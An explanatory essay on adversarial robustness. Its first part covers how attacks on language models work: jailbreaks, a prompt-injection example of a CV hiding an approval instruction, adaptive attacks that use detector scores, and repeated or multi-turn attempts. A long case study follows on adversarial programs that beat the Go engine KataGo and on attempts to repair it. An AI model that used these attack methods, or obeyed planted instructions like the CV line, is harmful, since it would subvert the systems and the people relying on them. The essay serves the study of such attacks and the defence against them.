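# When small flaws in strong AI systems become decisive under stronger adversaries

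## What does it mean for a small flaw to become decisive?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep working properly while someone tries to make it fail. The problem goes back at least to the mid-2000s, when researchers showed that a sender could get a junk message past a spam filter by altering it just enough. In 2013 two groups found the same weakness in neural networks, including image classifiers. A change too small for a person to notice could switch the network's answer to one the attacker had picked. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes this history in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and adds that researchers often publish defences tested against fairly weak attackers, which stronger attackers then break.

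Language models brought two new kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give help its safeguards should refuse. A prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in material an AI agent will read, to redirect the agent. For example, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it.

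Many systems that fail in these ways are otherwise excellent. The programs in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) play the board game Go far better than any human, but consistently lose to opponents who have learned one odd strategy. The question is when an opponent can reliably exploit a rare or minor failure.

### Average case and worst case

Average-case performance is how well a system does on inputs from ordinary use. Worst-case performance is how well it does on the inputs that are worst for it. Estimating the average is easy, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out: sample a few hundred inputs and take the mean. The worst case has no such shortcut, because somebody has to find the bad inputs first. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) writes it as

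$$\text{AdvRobustness}(f) = 1 - \sup_{a \in \mathfrak{A}} \text{Risk}(a, f),$$

where $f$ is the model, $\mathfrak{A}$ is the set of attacks the evaluator allows, and Risk is the expected damage from attack $a$. The "sup" picks out the most damaging attack in the set, where an average-case measure would take a mean. A lot hangs on $\mathfrak{A}$. Add attacks to the set and the robustness score can only stay level or fall.

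Computer security distinguished random errors from deliberate attacks long before machine learning needed to. *Programming Satan's computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) describes cryptographic protocols of only two to five messages in which people kept finding bugs years after publication, and attributes this to a hostile opponent who can alter messages at will. *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (Schneier, 2001) explains that a reliable program has to survive random errors ("Murphy's computer"), while a secure one has to survive an intelligent enemy who repeatedly causes the worst failure at the worst moment ("Satan's computer").

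A failure rate from ordinary testing measures chance failures on the inputs the tester happened to draw. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this rate can mislead. Real users may send different inputs from the tester's, or they may send the same kind of input in far greater numbers, since a typical test set holds hundreds or thousands of queries and deployed language models process billions a day. An adversary is the extreme case of the first problem, because they choose inputs that make the system fail.

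Random testing is also very bad at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so the tester can hardly tell it from a system that never fails. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that confidence in a failure rate below ε requires at least 1/ε trials. A carmaker that wants to show fewer than one crash per 100 million miles has to drive at least 100 million miles.

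### One failure in 10,000

Suppose a system fails on 1 in 10,000 random inputs, and that the failing inputs fail every time.

| Who chooses the inputs | Inputs tried | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user | 1 | 0.01% |
| A tester, at random | 1,000 | about 10% |
| A persistent attacker, at random | 10,000 | about 63% |
| A more persistent attacker, at random | 30,000 | about 95% |
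| An attacker who can find a failing input directly | 1 | 100% |

Every row describes the same system, with the same 0.01% failure rate. The 63% is the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 tries, $1 - (1 - 1/10{,}000)^{10{,}000}$. Ten thousand tries produce one failure on average, but some runs produce two or three and over a third produce none. The tester in the second row will report a perfect score nine times in ten.

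The clause "fail every time" matters here. Suppose instead that every input carries the same 1-in-10,000 chance of failure, which is plausible because language models sample their answers at random. The tester would still measure a 0.01% failure rate, but no input would be weaker than the others, so even the cleverest adversary would do no better than an ordinary user.

Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given query brings out the bad behaviour its elicitation probability, and report that much of the risk often comes from the few queries where that probability is highest. Uesato and colleagues note that an adversary who knew all these probabilities would succeed fastest by repeating the single input most likely to cause a failure. A random tester's chance of finding a failure on each attempt is therefore the mean of the probabilities,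 while an ideal adversary's is the maximum. The ratio between them shows how much an adversary can gain by searching, and it can be enormous. In a simulation where a humanoid robot had to stay standing, random testing took about 110,000 attempts to make a typical trained agent fall, while an adversary with a learned predictor of failures took about 33.

### What makes an adversary stronger

Security researchers write down their assumptions about the attacker in a threat model, which Carlini and colleagues divide into goals, knowledge and capabilities. An attack success rate is the share of attempted goals on which an attack succeeds within a stated budget, and it means little without a threat model. *Physical AI* (2026) warns against comparing success rates across different threat models.

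The simplest way for an attacker to be stronger is to have more tries, as in the table. Feedback also makes each try more useful. An attacker who sees only the model's final text learns whether an attempt worked, but one who also sees the model's internal scores can tell which failed attempts came close and build on those. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested an attack program against four detectors, which are filters that screen text for planted instructions. The program received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth.

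Attackers also differ in how much they know about the defence. A static attack is fixed in advance without regard to the defence, such as a public list of old jailbreaks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of it and limited only by the threat model. The choice between the two can almost entirely determine how strong a defence looks. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One of the 12, MELON, shows the effect of knowledge fairly cleanly. It runs an AI agent twice and compares what the agent does. An automated search beat it 76% of the time without being told how it worked, and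 95% of the time with full details. Carlini and colleagues reject the assumption that attackers will lack such details, on the basis of Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, which is that designers should assume the enemy knows the system.

Access to the weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine its behaviour, may help an attacker less than expected. An attacker with the weights can calculate which small change to an input pushes the model towards failure. (Full knowledge of a model is called "white-box" access, little or none is "black-box", and anything between is "gray-box".) This works very well for image classifiers, but it is less clear how well it works for language models, because text comes in discrete pieces and a small change of wording can have large, unpredictable effects. Nasr and colleagues still call such attacks unreliable. They can also take a lot of computation.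 *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured attacks on a small open model and found that reaching 50% success took about 400 trillion arithmetic operations per request with a weight-based method, against 23 trillion with stock templates that need no weights. Having the weights can't hurt an attacker, who can still use methods that don't need them.

Defenders can overestimate a system's robustness if they test it only against attacks that use little computing power. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested a document-search model before and after adversarial training, which teaches a system to resist attacks by training it on them. Under a small attack budget, the training seemed to cut attack success a great deal. The improvement looked much smaller when the attack could track twice as many candidates for four times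 as many steps.

Some attackers are also more skilled than others. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with over 500 human participants. On a subset of the scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Several hundred people make a great many attempts between them, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from skill.

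### When an exploit counts as decisive

A flaw is decisive when an attacker can exploit it reliably and repeatedly, using few resources relative to the gain.

How reliable an attack needs to be depends on the consequences of failure. A method that works once in a hundred tries is almost certain to succeed at least once if the attacker can fail a thousand times unnoticed, but it is nearly worthless if each failure risks a ban or an alarm. David C similarly argues that an attacker will probably have to refine the attack, which gives defenders a chance to notice the failed attempts.

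NIST calls an attack universal if it works across many different requests, and transferable if it works on systems other than the one where the attacker found it. The Go exploit transferred to other superhuman programs, and human experts could use it without a computer's help.

Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow the idea of a work factor from classical security, meaning the computational effort an adversary needs to break a system. They imagine asking two models for a defamatory article. One complies at once, and the other refuses nine times before complying on the tenth attempt. If the attacker is allowed ten tries, the attack success rate is 100% for both models, although breaking the second takes ten times the effort. They conclude that defenders should aim to make attacks require more effort than realistic attackers can manage, rather than to make them impossible.

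That seems right for attackers who want money. It is less convincing for something like instructions for a dangerous weapon, where a single success can be catastrophic and is worth almost any expense to the attacker. Nasr and colleagues apply a stricter standard anyway, and would not call a defence computationally secure if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in 24 hours.

### Four routes from small to decisive

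A small flaw might become decisive in at least four ways. Each is a hypothesis that could be false for a given system.

The crudest way to exploit a small flaw is repetition, which means trying again until the rare failure occurs. This works only if the failure has some real chance of occurring on the goal the attacker cares about. Jones and colleagues found that it often does, and that even jailbreaks that look ineffective occasionally produce harmful answers if someone resamples enough. If success levels off as attempts increase, repetition isn't working.

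Searching for the region of inputs where a system is likely to fail depends on failures having some structure, so that one failure or near miss hints at where the next one is. When failures are rare, there are few such hints. Uesato and colleagues addressed this by learning from earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which failed more often and in related ways. Their method would have had little useful information if the final agent had failed in entirely new ways.

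An attacker can also steer a long interaction towards failure through steps that each look harmless. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared single messages with multi-turn conversations aimed at the same kinds of harmful goal, and found that the conversations exposed more failures, including through messages that were harmless alone. But as *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out, one multi-turn method may beat another because it steers better or because it has a larger search budget. Comparisons with single messages have the same problem, since a six-turn conversation uses six queries. Steering therefore counts as a separate route to failure only if it works better than the same number of fresh attempts.

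The last route is reuse. Against the system that fails on 1 input in 10,000, an attacker who draws inputs at random needs a million tries, on average, to cause 100 failures. An attacker who draws at random until the first failure and then replays that input needs about 10,100, roughly a hundredth as many. An exploit may not work on other systems, however. When Ehghaghi and colleagues tuned attack strings on one open model and tried them on another, only 15% of the requests went through. The defender may also find the exploit and block it, though David C warns that blocking known phrases does little against prompt injection because attackers can rephrase them endlessly.

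### The opposite possibility

Some flaws may stay small however hard anyone attacks them, as could happen with the dice-rolling system above. Exploiting a flaw may also take more computation than current technology can deliver, which Nasr and colleagues point out is why many real security mechanisms hold. The victim can also limit a flaw by doing more computation itself. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found attacks that become much less effective when the victim searches more positions before each move.

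There is some similar evidence for recent language models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested automated jailbreaks on three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests. Static templates were tried about 47,000 times on each of two models and succeeded 0.17% and 0.04% of the time. An adaptive method that grows a tree of candidate prompts and prunes the weak branches succeeded between 5% and 9% of the time on all three. Its successes usually came within one or two rounds of refinement, and further rounds added little.

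Franco concludes that the models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". That holds for an attacker who will take any harmful answer, but an attacker with one particular request failed more than nine times in ten, so the flaw was far from decisive in that case. But the pressure wasn't very sustained. The tree search went only three levels deep, and a second method did no better with up to twelve rounds. A determined attacker could make far more attempts than either method allowed.

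It is hard to show that a flaw is small, because a failed attack shows only that this attacker failed, while one working exploit is enough to show that the flaw is not small. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses, regularly misses failures before release and leaves organisations to act on partial assurance. Cryptographers can sometimes prove a bound that covers every possible attacker, but NIST notes that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no proofs of that strength. The evidence that a flaw is small is therefore mostly a record of who has tried to exploit it and how hard they tried.

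## How did a weak player learn to beat superhuman Go engines?

David Wu released KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go, in 2019. By 2022 it was the strongest Go program available to the public. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Their program won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, yet it lost to a novice. Professionals and enthusiasts had spent years playing against KataGo and analysing their own games with it, but as far as the team knows, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

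### Groups, liberties and capture

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones don't move once placed. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. Players may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Whoever controls more of the board then wins.

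Much of the skill in Go lies in judging which groups will survive. A group is dead when its owner can no longer save it, and players often leave dead stones on the board because capturing them would waste a move. Most groups branch like a tree, but occasionally one forms a loop around some of the opponent's stones. The opponent can capture these cyclic groups like any other, by surrounding them from the outside and filling their liberties.

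### How KataGo picks a move

KataGo combines a neural network with search. For a given position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. KataGo can also play without search by using those move probabilities directly, and Wang and colleagues estimate that it then matches a top-100 European player.

The search makes it far stronger. It builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, and the number of "visits" is roughly the number of positions it adds before KataGo moves. To decide where to add the next one, the search starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

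$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimated value of the positions already explored after move $c$, and $\hat\pi(c)$ is the network's probability for that move. $S$ counts the positions explored so far from the current one, $S(c)$ counts those that come after $c$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that the network rates as likely but the search has barely explored. (On the opponent's turns, the search uses the mirror image of this rule and follows the moves that look worst for KataGo.)

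The network therefore affects both which moves the search examines and how it scores them. If the network rates a doomed group as safe, the search may not correct the mistake until it reaches the capture.

KataGo's playing strength rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of search visits it makes per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that it becomes superhuman at around 128 visits. At 512 visits, they estimate that it is rated more than 600 points above the best human on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means winning about 90% of games.

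KataGo learned Go through self-play, playing both sides of each game. Training adjusts the network's move probabilities to match the moves that the search favors, and its estimate of who will win to match the game's result. As the network improves, so does the search, which then produces better games to learn from. The version that the team attacked had trained on about 57 million self-play games. This took at least 15,881 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day.

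### Training against a frozen opponent

The adversary learned in much the same way, except that its opponent was a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own turns, so that it wouldn't learn to imitate KataGo.

The adversary had gray-box access, which here meant it could feed any position into KataGo's network and read the output, but could not see the weights. Anyone who downloads KataGo has at least that much access. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

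The main change was to the adversary's search, which sampled a move from KataGo's own network whenever it reached a KataGo turn. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own network because the opponent is a copy of itself. An adversary that did this against KataGo would predict its own moves instead of KataGo's. Using KataGo's network let the adversary find plans that worked against KataGo even if a sensible player would refute them.

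The faster version of this method predicts KataGo's moves as though KataGo weren't searching, so it underestimates KataGo when search is on. A more accurate version runs a full KataGo search at every simulated KataGo turn, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses. The team mostly used the faster version.

The adversary started with random weights and a small network that needed about a fiftieth as much computation per position as KataGo's. It would have lost almost every game against the finished KataGo, leaving it few wins to learn from. The team therefore started it against early versions of KataGo, whose developers publish its whole training history, and switched to a stronger version each time the adversary won more than half its games. The longest run had 28 stages. The adversary first played 11 versions of KataGo without search. The team then kept the last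 version and raised KataGo's search from 2 visits to 131,072, requiring the adversary to win 75% of its games before each increase. Uesato and colleagues had likewise learned from weaker versions of their simulated robot.

### The pass attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's.

The adversary wins by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secures one corner, leaves a few weak stones elsewhere, and lets KataGo spread over nearly all the rest of the board. When KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, which ends the game. Two human players would agree that the weak stones were dead and that KataGo had won easily. But under the rules that computers use, an empty area counts for a player only if it borders no enemy stones, so a few leftover stones can cancel KataGo's points for a huge area.

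Passing was a real mistake, because KataGo had trained under these scoring rules and the team had switched off the optional settings that make it pass early for the convenience of human opponents. The network's estimates were also badly wrong. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its network gave it a better than 99.5% chance of winning and predicted a margin of about 135 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by about 86.

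A little search stopped this attack. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell from 100% to 15%. An adversary that simulated KataGo's search exactly still won 88% of games at 8 visits, but only 8% at 16, and its attack stopped working at 32, well below the number of visits KataGo needs to be superhuman. Search probably helps because KataGo's mistake can lose the game so quickly. Once KataGo has passed, the adversary can end the game by passing too, and a search that reaches the end of a game uses the true result instead of the network's estimate.

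The team also patched KataGo to stop it from passing while a pass could still change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

### The cyclic attack

Next, the team trained a new adversary from scratch against the patched KataGo. This one found a different weakness.

The new adversary plays badly from the start, and KataGo soon has a large lead. Early in the game, the adversary builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, forming a loop. The adversary then slowly surrounds the loop, and KataGo often doesn't respond directly. Finally, the adversary captures the whole loop, and KataGo cannot recover.

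In one game the team analysed move by move, the adversary started the small group on move 20 and began its encirclement on move 74. KataGo could still have saved its stones until move 189, with simple moves that someone who had played Go for a few months might have found. In such games, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often one move before the capture.

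The table gives both attacks' win rates against the same unpatched version of KataGo. The pass adversary used 200 visits per move and the cyclic adversary used 600.

| KataGo's visits per move | Pass attack | Cyclic attack |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% (160 games) | 100% (1,000 games) |
| 8 | 15%, or 88% with exact simulation of KataGo | not reported |
| 16 | 8% with exact simulation of KataGo | not reported |
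| 32 | attack fails | not reported |
| 4,096 | not reported | 97.3% (1,000 games) |
| 1 million | not reported | 82% (50 games) |
| 10 million | not reported | 72% (50 games) |

Against the patched KataGo, the cyclic adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games at 4,096 visits. The patch was therefore not what made KataGo vulnerable.

The adversary tends to win or lose by a lot because it gives away most of the board to set its trap. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's collection of game records, shows eight games against KataGo at 10 million visits. The adversary won six by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5.

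### How much does search protect KataGo?

More search clearly helped KataGo. With only 50 games at each of the two highest settings, the fall from 82% to 72% could be chance, but the fall from 97.3% is too large for that. The protection was very expensive, though. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour even on high-end home hardware, and KataGo still lost most of its games. (The team ran this setting with 1,024 parallel threads so that the games would finish in a reasonable time, which makes each visit somewhat less useful.)

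The reason search helped is less obvious. KataGo might have judged the loops better, or it might have played differently and built fewer of them. To try to separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier, weaker cyclic adversary and returned to the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. They found that more search did improve its judgement. At 1,600 visits, KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten positions. At 50,000 visits it preferred a winning move in five, and at 500,000 visits in eight.

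The final adversary was harder to escape. The team took five of its wins against KataGo at 1 million visits and again went back to the last position where KataGo could have avoided losing. Even with 1 billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions. That much search could still help in a full game if it led KataGo to avoid such positions.

The final adversary's traps were also longer. In 25 of the games it won against KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came an average of about 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape, compared with about 6.4 in games where KataGo had searched less. A longer trap puts the capture further beyond the reach of the search. The adversary had kept training against KataGo at increasing visit counts, and had probably learned to favor traps that still worked as the search grew.

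Giving the adversary more search did little. It did best with 128 to 600 visits, and more than 600 didn't help and may have hurt. KataGo was looking much further ahead, so the adversary's advantage came from what it had learned about KataGo.

### How much training did the attack need?

The adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, just under 14% of what KataGo's training had used. Most of its success came earlier than that.

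| Adversary's training, as a share of KataGo's computing power | Win rate against patched KataGo at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|
| 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 7.6% | 94% |
| 14.0% | 95.7% |

The table leaves out a long period in which the adversary almost never beat a superhuman KataGo. After about 220 million training steps, it consistently beat KataGo without search, mainly by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, but its win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits was still close to zero. By about 270 million steps, it had mostly switched to capturing cyclic groups. Until nearly 500 million steps, though, its traps were too short to work well against any opponent that used search. The final version had trained for 545 million steps.

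An adversary trained for 220 million steps would have easily beaten KataGo's network without search, but lost nearly every game with search on. Someone who stopped training there would have had good evidence for the wrong conclusion, that search protects KataGo, and the results would not have shown how close a working attack was.

Increasing the adversary's training from 7.6% to 14% of KataGo's computing power added less than two points at 4,096 visits. But by then the adversary was practising against opponents with up to 131,072 visits, which may be why it still won at 10 million. These games were slow to generate because KataGo had to run its search on every one of its turns, so the adversary used 14% of KataGo's computing power but played less than 2% as many games.

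### A weak player with a strong trick

The cyclic adversary is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It also played over 2,300 games against the public during a month on the online server KGS, where it settled at around 17 kyu, a novice rank.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats top professionals, and any of those professionals would easily beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues treat a cycle like this as the sign of a real exploit. If the adversary had simply been a better Go player than KataGo, its wins wouldn't have revealed any particular weakness. The adversary wasn't at its best against humans, because it predicted their moves as though they were KataGo, but the team doubts that better predictions would have changed the results.

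As the adversary trained, it won less often against a version from early in KataGo's own training, which was much weaker than later versions but harder to catch in this way. The team's analysis suggests that this early version made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and that some of these happened to save the threatened group.

### Other engines and human attackers

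The team next tried the adversary on two other superhuman engines without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Its search was still predicting KataGo's replies, so it often mispredicted these opponents' moves. The win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either engine.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, did much better after studying the adversary's games, and he played without a computer's help. According to the team's page *Human games*, he beat KataGo and Leela Zero while each was using 100,000 visits per move. He also won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, and 14 of 15 against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available to play on KGS. In the game he lost to JBXKata005, he still captured the cyclic group, but the program had enough points elsewhere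 to win.

Pelrine even won after giving JBXKata005 nine handicap stones, free stones the weaker player gets at the start. A top human with nine stones would beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

Training had fitted the adversary closely to the way KataGo plays, and it lost much of its skill against other opponents. Finding the flaw had taken over two thousand GPU-days, but Pelrine needed only to study some games to pick up the general idea and adapt it. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt, and Sai. In terms of the four routes in the previous section, the adversary found the flaw by directed search and steered each game towards it, and after that anyone could reuse it.

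### What weaker tests had shown

Before this, most of the evidence about Go engines came from games against strong opponents. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, and KataGo was stronger still. Those matches were good evidence of how well the engines handled normal Go, but they showed little about how the engines handled cyclic groups, which are very uncommon in normal play.

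Simple attacks would have revealed only slightly more. Wang and colleagues wrote programs that played random moves, filled in the edge of the board, drew a spiral or mirrored KataGo's moves. The edge attack won 45% of its games as White against unpatched KataGo playing without search. None of the programs did well once KataGo searched with 4 visits per move, or against the patched version even without search. A tester who tried only these attacks would have concluded that the patch worked and that KataGo was robust.

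People already knew about other blind spots in Go programs. The programs often misjudged "ladders", a beginner's tactic in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and sometimes overlooked the capture of very large groups. Wu had dealt with these by adding hand-written code that gives the network the relevant facts, but this only works for weaknesses the developer knows about. Wu suggested that loops are also hard for such networks to judge, but nobody had known that an opponent could use them to win consistently.

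Timbers and colleagues developed the most similar attack at about the same time, against a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program. Their adversary won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that AlphaZero's strength at 800 visits was somewhere between that of the world's top 300 players and slightly superhuman. A clearly superhuman engine might therefore still have withstood such an attack.

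### Two champions against the engines

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match in Seoul. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, although Pelrine had already beaten it. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) makes the narrower claim that Shin was the first professional to beat it in an official game.

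Shin won by playing ordinary Go to a very high standard, under conditions that favored him. He received two handicap stones in every game. KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). It had 20 seconds for each move, while Shin had five hours per game, and it had to stop calculating during his turns.

Shin lost the first game after an unexpected third move from KataGo upset his preparation. For the second, he chose a long, well-studied opening that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He won by 4.5 points. In the third, he again avoided fights and concentrated on securing territory, and won by 11.5 points, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

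Two stones are worth about 17 points, so Shin finished both of his wins with a smaller lead than he had started with, which suggests that KataGo was still the stronger player. The match showed roughly how large a head start the best human needs in normal play. Pelrine had won while giving his opponent nine stones, but that result doesn't measure how well he plays Go. Shin didn't try a cyclic attack, so his match didn't test whether KataGo could still fall for one.

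A month later Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion who lost 0–3 to AlphaGo in 2017, described the other way of winning in a livestream. According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he said people can now beat the best engines by "playing dumb". He explained that researchers had set a very weak AI against strong ones, and humans then found that they could copy its approach and win, even while giving the engine nine stones. Ke called this a bug and not a win by real strength. His description closely fits the work of Wang and colleagues.

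Ke added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the bug. This is plausible, since AlphaGo also combined neural networks with a tree search and later versions learned from self-play, but nobody has tested it. His explanation, that the AI doesn't know what such a player is doing, is incomplete. The programs that played random moves or filled in the edge played about as senselessly as possible, and KataGo beat them easily with a little search. The bad moves in the cyclic attack follow a definite plan, which took a sophisticated search to find, although people can now learn it from examples.

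### Why self-play missed the flaw

Self-play corrects a mistake only if the program's opponent, a copy of itself, exploits it. Suppose KataGo builds a cyclic group during a training game. Its opponent uses the same network and also rates the group as safe, so it is unlikely to spend dozens of moves surrounding it. The group survives, and the network gets no signal that its rating was wrong. Cyclic groups are also so rare that this situation probably arises in few training games.

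Self-play removes the easy exploits. If a simple trick works, one copy of the engine will probably stumble on it and the other will learn to counter it. The remaining flaws are ones that neither copy tends to reach.

Idealised forms of self-play end in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training only approximates them, in a game with about $10^{172}$ possible positions. There was some reason to hope that great skill would compensate, because Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that games like Go become less like rock-paper-scissors as the players improve. That may well hold among players who are all trying to play good Go, but it did not protect KataGo from an opponent trained only to beat it.

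Wu hypothesizes that the network misjudged loops in particular because it counts liberties by passing information from stone to stone along a group. In a loop, that information may go round and round, so that the network counts the same liberties repeatedly and greatly overestimates how many the group has.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence that the loop itself matters. They changed a stone or two to break a loop while leaving the game almost the same. In two such pairs of positions, many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. Inside the network, the difference was mostly in a few channels at layer 26. This fits Wu's idea but doesn't confirm it, because a network could treat loops as special for other reasons.

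In December 2022, Wu began running some training games from positions where the attack was already under way. This was the natural remedy if bad cyclic groups had almost always gone unpunished in self-play.

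## Did repairing the Go engine remove the flaw?

By December 2023, David Wu's repair had stopped KataGo from losing any games to the adversary that prompted the repair. But Tseng and colleagues, who included several members of the original team, could still train new adversaries that beat the repaired program, mostly by capturing cyclic groups again. They then tried two other defences and broke those too.

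When the exploit first became public, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* described two possibilities. KataGo might almost have the right concepts, with one or two bugs that some extra training could fix. Or it might have so many errors that somebody could always train a new adversary, however many the developers fixed. The three defences test fairly directly which is true.

### What a repair would have to achieve

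The original adversary does not adapt, so a network that beats it has only learned to handle an attack its developers had already seen. Tseng and colleagues therefore also trained new adversaries against each repaired network.

One proposed standard for robustness that doesn't depend on any particular attack is "human robustness". Suppose an all-knowing observer can hand some of the program's moves to a person of ordinary skill. The program is human-robust if that person, without hindsight, could not consistently and deliberately get a much better result. A program that plays far better than any human should meet this standard easily. None of the repaired networks does, because an amateur can defend against these attacks virtually every time.

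Under the other two standards, training an adversary that beats the program should take a lot of computing power, and the program should be able to overcome its weaknesses efficiently by searching more.

### Training on hand-made positions

From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. Wu added other kinds of cyclic position as online players found them, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

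After five months of repairs, Wang and colleagues tuned their old adversary against the current network and won 47% of games when the network used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further against the strongest network of December 2023, which they estimate is superhuman from about 64 visits. The new adversary won 91% of games when the network used 512 visits, 65% at 4,096 and 27% at 65,536. It still attacked cyclic groups, but it almost always built the same shape inside the loop.

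In February 2024, Wu added positions from this adversary's games to the training. The team then trained another adversary, which used a longer and larger loop. It beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

The first version of the paper, which Tseng and colleagues released in June 2024, reported that raising the adversary's win rate from 0% back to 91% took 19% as much computing power as the defence. The final version reports a 92% win rate using 8% as much. These later figures match the attack on the May 2024 network. Tuning the original adversary for that attack took about 1,450 GPU-days, while KataGo had trained for about 18,400 GPU-days since the repair began.

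These percentages make the attack's computation look smaller than it was, because KataGo's developers were mainly trying to make it stronger, and more than 99% of its games in that period were ordinary self-play. The attack's total computation is more informative on its own, at about two weeks on 100 graphics processors, which a well-funded lab could afford but few hobbyists could.

### The gift attack

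An adversary tuned from a cyclic attack tends to find another cyclic attack. To encourage more variety, the team went back to an early adversary that hadn't yet learned cyclic attacks and could beat KataGo only when KataGo played without search. They trained it against the December 2023 network, and it found a new attack that won 91% of games at 512 visits. This training used 6% as much computing power as KataGo's own training.

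The attack described in *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) uses the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier board position. KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones for nothing. KataGo then tries to capture one back, but superko forbids it. The adversary keeps the point, and a dead group comes back to life.

This mistake is strange because KataGo trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves those rules forbid. The sacrifice wouldn't have helped KataGo even without those rules.

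Extra search protects KataGo better against the gift attack than against cyclic attacks, probably because the gift attack takes only a few moves, so a search can reach the bad outcome fairly easily. But KataGo had a second serious weakness, unrelated to loops, that a year of training on cyclic positions had not removed.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Wu could only add attacks that somebody had already found. Tseng and colleagues automated the process, starting from the undefended network of June 2022 and the original adversary. In each round, they trained the network until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary until it won most of its games again or used up its budget. The network played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the adversary, a far larger share than in Wu's repair, and the rest against itself.

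Each network soon won over 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, and it kept beating the earlier adversaries. But after nine rounds, the newest adversary still beat the newest network in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

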